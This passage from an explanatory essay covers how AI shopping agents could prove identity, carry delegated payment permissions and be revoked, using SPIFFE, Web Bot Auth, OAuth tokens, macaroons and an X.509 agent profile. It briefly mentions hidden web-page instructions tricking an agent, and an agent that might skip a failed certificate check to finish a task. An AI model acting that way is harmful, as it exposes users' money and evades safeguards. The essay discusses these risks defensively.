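of cases. With 100 clean checks and 95% confidence (*α* = 0.05), the limit is about 3%. A model that misbehaved in one payment out of a thousand would probably pass. Models also vary in how exactly they repeat themselves. Among nine that Zhou tested, this varied almost sixfold, so a mismatch does not always reveal a swap.

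### Workload certificates

SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs inside an organisation's own systems, is the most mature of the main designs. Basket could use it.

1. Basket runs a signing server whose root key is the trust anchor for its own systems.
2. When the payment sub-agent starts, helper software on the same machine inspects it, for example to see which container it runs in.
3. If the details match an entry that Basket has registered, the server issues a short-lived certificate for a name such as spiffe://basket.example/agent/payer.
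4. Basket's other services check that certificate against Basket's root, and the helper software renews it automatically.

Many organisations already use SPIFFE. It works inside Basket because Basket controls the machines it vouches for, but shop.example can't inspect those machines and has no particular reason to trust Basket's root. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) adds that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container, but doesn't show which model is running or how it behaves.

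### Signed requests from bots

Web Bot Auth, which is meant for the open web, has a bot sign each request with a private key and publish the matching public key at a fixed location on a domain it controls (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Basket's agent would sign the shop's name and the time along with the request, so nobody could reuse the signature later at another site. The shop would fetch the public key from basket.example and use it to check the signature.

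Web Bot Auth therefore relies on the existing web for trust. Whoever controls basket.example can publish a new key, so the attackers who took over three country domains in September 2026 could have impersonated bots from the domains they captured. Web Bot Auth is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, but Cloudflare and some agent companies already use it.

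A shop that can recognise Basket still can't tell Basket's customers apart. If one of them abuses the service, the shop may have to block them all. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the company now offers sites a "Hashed User ID" that lets them act against a single account behind a shared agent. Like the pseudonyms of personhood credentials, the identifier should differ from site to site, so sites can't link Maya's visits. Rijo also reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF, but its members are unnamed.

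### Delegation tokens

Neither design shows that Maya asked for anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth to show this. OAuth is the standard behind buttons that let one app read data held by another. The extension uses three signed statements, or tokens.

1. Maya logs in to an identity provider, which signs a user token about her. People already use such tokens when they log in to one website through another.
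2. She registers her agent with the provider. An agent token describes the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that contains hashes of the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.

The identity provider's key is the trust anchor. The delegation token is a research proposal, but it builds on a login system that is widely used. The token's main advantage is that it names both Maya and the agent. Many agents now use their owner's login, so the website's records can't show which of the two acted.

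A sub-agent needs another token with narrower permissions. South's white paper describes two ways to create one. The agent can request it from a central server, which makes the permission easier to withdraw but adds a delay. The agent can also create the token itself, without contacting a server, using a format such as macaroons.

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash *H*, which only someone with the key can compute. Suppose Maya's payment provider has a secret key *k* and gives the shopping agent the value

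*t*₀ = *H*(*k*, "Maya, at most €120")

The agent then computes

*t*₁ = *H*(*t*₀, "only shop.example, at most €95")

and passes *t*₁ and both texts to the sub-agent, but keeps *t*₀. The payment provider knows *k*, so it can repeat both steps and compare the result. The sub-agent can add another restriction in the same way, but cannot remove one because it can't work back from *t*₁ to *t*₀. The shop cannot check a macaroon itself, since it does not know *k*. A newer format called Biscuits uses public keys instead, which anyone can check.

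### Registries and a certificate for agents

Maya's agent might also want to find agents it has never dealt with. Raskar, Chari and colleagues propose the NANDA index, a directory designed for billions of agents, in *Beyond DNS* (2025). Each entry takes at most 120 bytes and points to a signed document listing the agent's addresses and abilities. Companies, industry groups or certification bodies would sign the claims in that document, and a relying party would choose which of these issuers to accept. The credentials would last less than five minutes. The index is a research design, with prototypes of some parts.

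Another proposal, *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), extends the certificate format that websites use. It adds fields for the agent's owner, its permitted actions, a trust level from 0 to 4, and how many levels of sub-agents it may have. An agent needs level 3 to make payments, and at level 4 a person must approve irreversible actions. A sub-agent may not have a higher trust level than its parent or any permission its parent lacks.

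The certificate authority (CA) that issues these certificates must confirm that the owner controls the domain name in them. It does not have to check whether the listed permissions make sense, and the draft recommends but does not require verifying the owner's legal identity. A company could therefore get a certificate that lists "pay" as a permission even if the CA never examined how the company's agent handles money.

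If the list of permissions is empty, only the trust level restricts the agent, so a fault that erased the list would widen the agent's authority. Software that does not recognise the new fields may ignore them, so an old program might accept a read-only agent's certificate without enforcing the limit. The issuer named in the sample certificate is CrossCert, the Korean company whose staff overrode warnings in Symantec's software. The certificate is only an illustration, but it shows that agents may well depend on some of the same issuers as websites.

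| Design | Trust anchor | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | The operator's own root | In wide use, mostly within organisations |
| Web Bot Auth | Control of the operator's domain | IETF draft, already in some use |
| Delegation token | The identity provider's key | Research proposal based on OAuth |
| NANDA index | Keys of the issuers a relying party accepts | Research prototype |
| X.509 profile for agents | Roots the relying party accepts | One author's draft, which expires in January 2027 |

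### Paying for the shoes

No deployed standard covers Maya's whole purchase, but a careful shop and payment provider could combine several designs.

1. Maya signs a permission for one pair of running shoes at no more than €120, valid until Friday.
2. The shopping agent visits shop.example and signs its requests. The shop checks the signatures against the key on basket.example.
3. The agent chooses a pair and starts the sub-agent, which gets a workload certificate from Basket's signing server.
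4. The shopping agent gives the sub-agent a narrower permission for one payment of up to €95 to this shop within ten minutes.
5. The sub-agent checks the shop's website certificate, then signs the payment request and sends it with both permissions.
6. The payment provider checks that Maya's permission is genuine and current, that the second permission is narrower, that the sub-agent holds the right key, and that nobody has already used the permission.

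Google's Agent Payments Protocol covers part of this chain. The user signs an "intent mandate" with her general instruction and a "cart mandate" for the specific purchase. If she has authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, provided the purchase meets her conditions exactly.

If a thief steals the private key that Basket's agent uses to sign its requests, they can pose as that agent at any site, but they cannot spend Maya's money if the payment provider requires her permission. A thief who breaks into Basket's systems could also take the permissions stored there. If 100,000 customers had unused permissions for €120 each, up to €12 million would be at risk. Limiting each permission to one payment and having it expire quickly would considerably reduce that amount.

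A failure at the identity provider is worse. Other parties would presumably get Maya's public key from the provider, so an intruder who controlled its signing system could create a false key for her and use it to sign any permission. Those permissions would pass every check that relied on the provider. The intruder could do the same for the provider's other users, just as DigiNotar's intruders could impersonate websites that had never been its customers.

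Maya's consent can also fail, even if every key is safe. She might approve a request without reading it, especially if her agents send her dozens a day, or she might write an ambiguous instruction. South and colleagues suggest having an AI system translate her words into exact rules, asking her to review them, and letting ordinary software enforce them. A hidden instruction on a web page might still trick the agent into buying bad shoes, but the software would stop the agent from spending €500 or paying a different shop.

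### Public logs suit operators

If a false personhood credential describes an invented person, no real person is there to notice it, but Basket could watch for false agent credentials issued under its public name. If CAs recorded agent credentials in Certificate Transparency (CT) logs, Basket could search for those issued under basket.example and report any it hadn't requested. A credential that lasted an hour would probably have expired before Basket reported it, but the log would still show that the issuer had a problem.

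Sharif's draft recommends logging but doesn't require it. Website CAs mostly waited to log certificates until Chrome was about to reject unlogged ones, so agent issuers may also wait until shops or payment providers refuse unlogged credentials. The draft suggests hiding details in the log entries, if a method is available, because the entries would reveal how many agents a company runs. Google refused a similar request for website certificates.

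*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes logging every action. Each agent would sign a short record of what it did and add the record's hash to a Merkle tree like those in CT. A later agent could then verify the steps that led to a request. This would make it hard to alter the records after an accident. But the tree would not reveal a payment that an agent never recorded, so the payment provider's records would still be necessary.

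Logs are less suitable for people who run an agent on their own computer, because an entry under their domain name might identify them and show when they used the agent.

### Withdrawing authority from a chain of agents

If Maya changes her mind after the sub-agent has started, withdrawing the shopping agent's permission is not enough, because the sub-agent has its own token and may have passed on part of its authority. South's white paper calls this problem largely unsolved. Macaroons make the problem worse, since the payment provider does not know which narrower versions of a macaroon exist until somebody presents one.

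Even a small failure rate adds up. Suppose an agent starts three sub-agents, each of these starts three more, and each of those again starts three. There are then 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sub-agents. If a revocation notice fails to reach any one of them 1% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one carries on is

1 − 0.99^39

or about 32%.

Systems can also report that a revocation has succeeded when it hasn't. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with gateways, programs that sit between agents and their tools and decide whether to allow each request. A gateway keeps its own copy of an agent's permission, so it must learn when somebody withdraws it. The authors divide revocation into six stages:

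- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: it puts a notice in a queue.
- C2: a receiver acknowledges the notice.
- C3: the receiver stores it.
- C4: every gateway starts to refuse the agent.
- C5: none of the agent's later requests takes effect during a stated period.

Their main experiment used two receivers, each of which passed revocation notices to its own four gateways. The team revoked an agent's permission and then sent 225 requests to create files or change a database. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225. The team then cut the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation seemed to have succeeded, but 112 of the 225 requests took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a separate set of machines.

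The 49.78% figure follows from the layout of the test, because the team had assigned exactly 112 requests to the four gateways it cut off. The experiment shows what can happen after such a fault, but not how often the fault occurs or what share of all revocations fail.

The paper also reports a test of a live AI agent on ten tasks, each run twice with revocation working and twice with it broken. The agent's permission was revoked after its first tool request. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 later requests. When it was broken, they allowed all 344, and 145 of those changed a file or database. The totals differ partly because the agent often stopped after a refusal. The test used one small model, which completed few of the tasks.

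One remedy is to count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the agent, although this would miss any gateway that someone forgot to register. In a separate simulation, gateways wrongly allowed far fewer requests when they had an independent way to fetch missed revocation notices. But when an attacker blocked half the notices, this method exceeded the researchers' limit on message traffic.

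Under Sharif's draft, relying parties would use OCSP to check an agent's status online at every interaction. Such checks worked badly in browsers, but they suit payments better than page visits, since a customer will tolerate a short delay and the provider can refuse the payment if it gets no answer. The draft also includes a "kill switch" that sends the operator's platform an order to stop the agent. If the platform can't reach the switch, it must stop the agent anyway, so someone who overloaded the switch could stop every agent that depended on it. The switch also would not stop a stolen copy of the agent running elsewhere.

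A single-use permission is probably the best protection for Maya's purchase. South's white paper recommends limits of this kind because they contain the damage even if revocation comes late. Revocation can't reverse a payment that has already gone through, so Maya would then need a refund.

### Ten million agents, renewed every hour

Short lifetimes limit the harm from a stolen key without anyone having to send a message, but they greatly increase the number of credentials. Suppose ten million agents each need a new credential every hour. That makes

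10,000,000 × 24 = 240,000,000

credentials a day, or almost 2,800 a second. By its own account in late 2025, Let's Encrypt often issued ten million certificates a day, so the agents would need about 24 times as many. If they renewed after 40 minutes to leave time for problems, the total would be 360 million. With five-minute credentials, as in the NANDA design, it would be at least 2.88 billion.

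Signing is easy, since one ordinary processor core can produce thousands of signatures a second. The issuer also has to check each request and stay online, which is harder. The fault that stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates for several hours in May would have left all ten million agents without valid credentials. Logging would be difficult too, since 240 million credentials a day is about 16 times the daily number of new CT records in 2022, when monitors already had trouble keeping up.

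Operators could avoid most of this by issuing credentials to their own agents, as they already do with SPIFFE. A public issuer would give Basket one certificate lasting several weeks, and Basket would use it to sign hourly credentials for its agents. If 10,000 operators each renewed a certificate every 30 days, public issuers would sign about 333 a day and could log them all.

This would make each operator a small issuer, which is safe only if Basket's certificate limits it to signing for names under basket.example and software strictly enforces that limit. The public logs would also no longer list individual agents, so Basket would need its own records to investigate an incident.

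### The agent has to check the shop too

Maya's sub-agent is also a relying party, because it must decide whether it has reached the real shop.example. Agents often connect through programming libraries that check neither CT nor revocation, a weakness the eMudhra case exposed. An attacker on the network with a forged certificate might therefore deceive the sub-agent, even though Maya's browser would have refused to connect.

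The attacker could then collect the payment permission. If it were a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it, they could use it at once. The payment provider could reduce this risk by accepting a permission only with a fresh signature from the sub-agent's key. FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for banking and similar services, already requires tokens tied to their holder in this way. Even with this protection, the attacker could show the agent a false price or insert instructions into the page.

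Some agents operate an ordinary browser and benefit from its certificate checks. But these agents look like their users to a website, which makes it harder to hold them to separate limits. When a certificate fails, a person sees a warning page, whereas an agent trying to finish a task might look for an option to skip the check. Ordinary software outside the model should therefore decide whether to continue.

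Operators have an advantage over millions of individual users because they can check certificates for all their agents in one place. Basket, for example, could send all its agents' traffic through a gateway that requires proof of CT logging and uses a browser maker's block lists. After the next CA failure, it would only have to update the gateway, though a mistake there would affect every agent.

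### One registry or many issuers

With a single issuer or registry for agents, shops would need only one trust anchor, and victims would know where to report a false credential. Without one, agents might need dozens of identities, because companies are already selling incompatible systems. South's white paper warns that each extra system adds its own weaknesses and more work for developers.

But a single registry could exclude an operator from most of the web, and its failure would affect every agent at once. Removing the registry after a scandal would be harder than removing Symantec, since customers would have no other registry to use. A company that runs such a registry may have other interests. Cloudflare, for example, sells websites tools to decide which agents to admit and to charge them for access. It has also announced wallets that would give agents a verifiable identity and a way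 to pay (Cloudflare, 2026). This does not show that Cloudflare would treat a rival's agents unfairly if it ran the registry, but the rival would want a way to appeal its decisions.

Having many issuers avoids these problems, but an attacker could again impersonate Basket by breaking into only the weakest one. Most agent operators already have a domain name, which they can use to prevent this. Basket could publish the name of its chosen issuer under its domain, and shops could reject credentials from any other. Someone who hijacked the domain could change that record, so shops should be wary of accepting large payments if it changed recently.

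The right number of issuers also depends on where agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. One issuer is fine inside a company, and a group of banks could agree on a short list of issuers. On the open web, several issuers with a common format and strict limits on the names each can certify seem safer than a single registry.

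The NANDA design is a compromise of this kind. Its index would link many registries, and a government or company could keep control of its own agents. The registries' issuers could also sign for one another, which would help agents work across borders. Such signing needs care, as Sectigo's signatures on eMudhra's weak keys showed.

### Who answers for what an agent does

If the sub-agent pays the wrong shop, Maya needs to know whom to hold responsible. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract and consumer law still applies, but a victim has to identify the company or person behind the agent before making a claim.

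The operator is usually the best party to identify first. Basket, the operator here, chose the model, set its tools and can stop it. It can also keep a private record of which customer each agent was serving and disclose that record if a court orders it. The shop sees only a pseudonym, which protects Maya's privacy better than putting her name in every credential. This works less well when people run freely available models on their own computers, because the operator may then be anonymous.

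Arbel and colleagues think holding humans responsible will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own but AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. It would act only through a digital certificate, and the AI system holding that certificate could give other agents limited permissions. A court could take the A-corp's money without deciding which of the many AI copies had misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues expect that AI systems that need the A-corp's resources would then supervise one another carefully.

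That expectation is untested, and an A-corp's certificate would be a tempting target. If the law treated every action with a valid certificate as the company's own, a thief who stole the key, or guessed a weak one like eMudhra's, could sell the company's assets and ruin it. A swindler could also set up an A-corp with no money and abandon it after the first lawsuit. For the credential to help victims, issuers would have to check that the entity had insurance or a deposit as well as a registered name. Someone would have to keep checking, because a company can spend its deposit or let its insurance lapse while its certificate is still valid.
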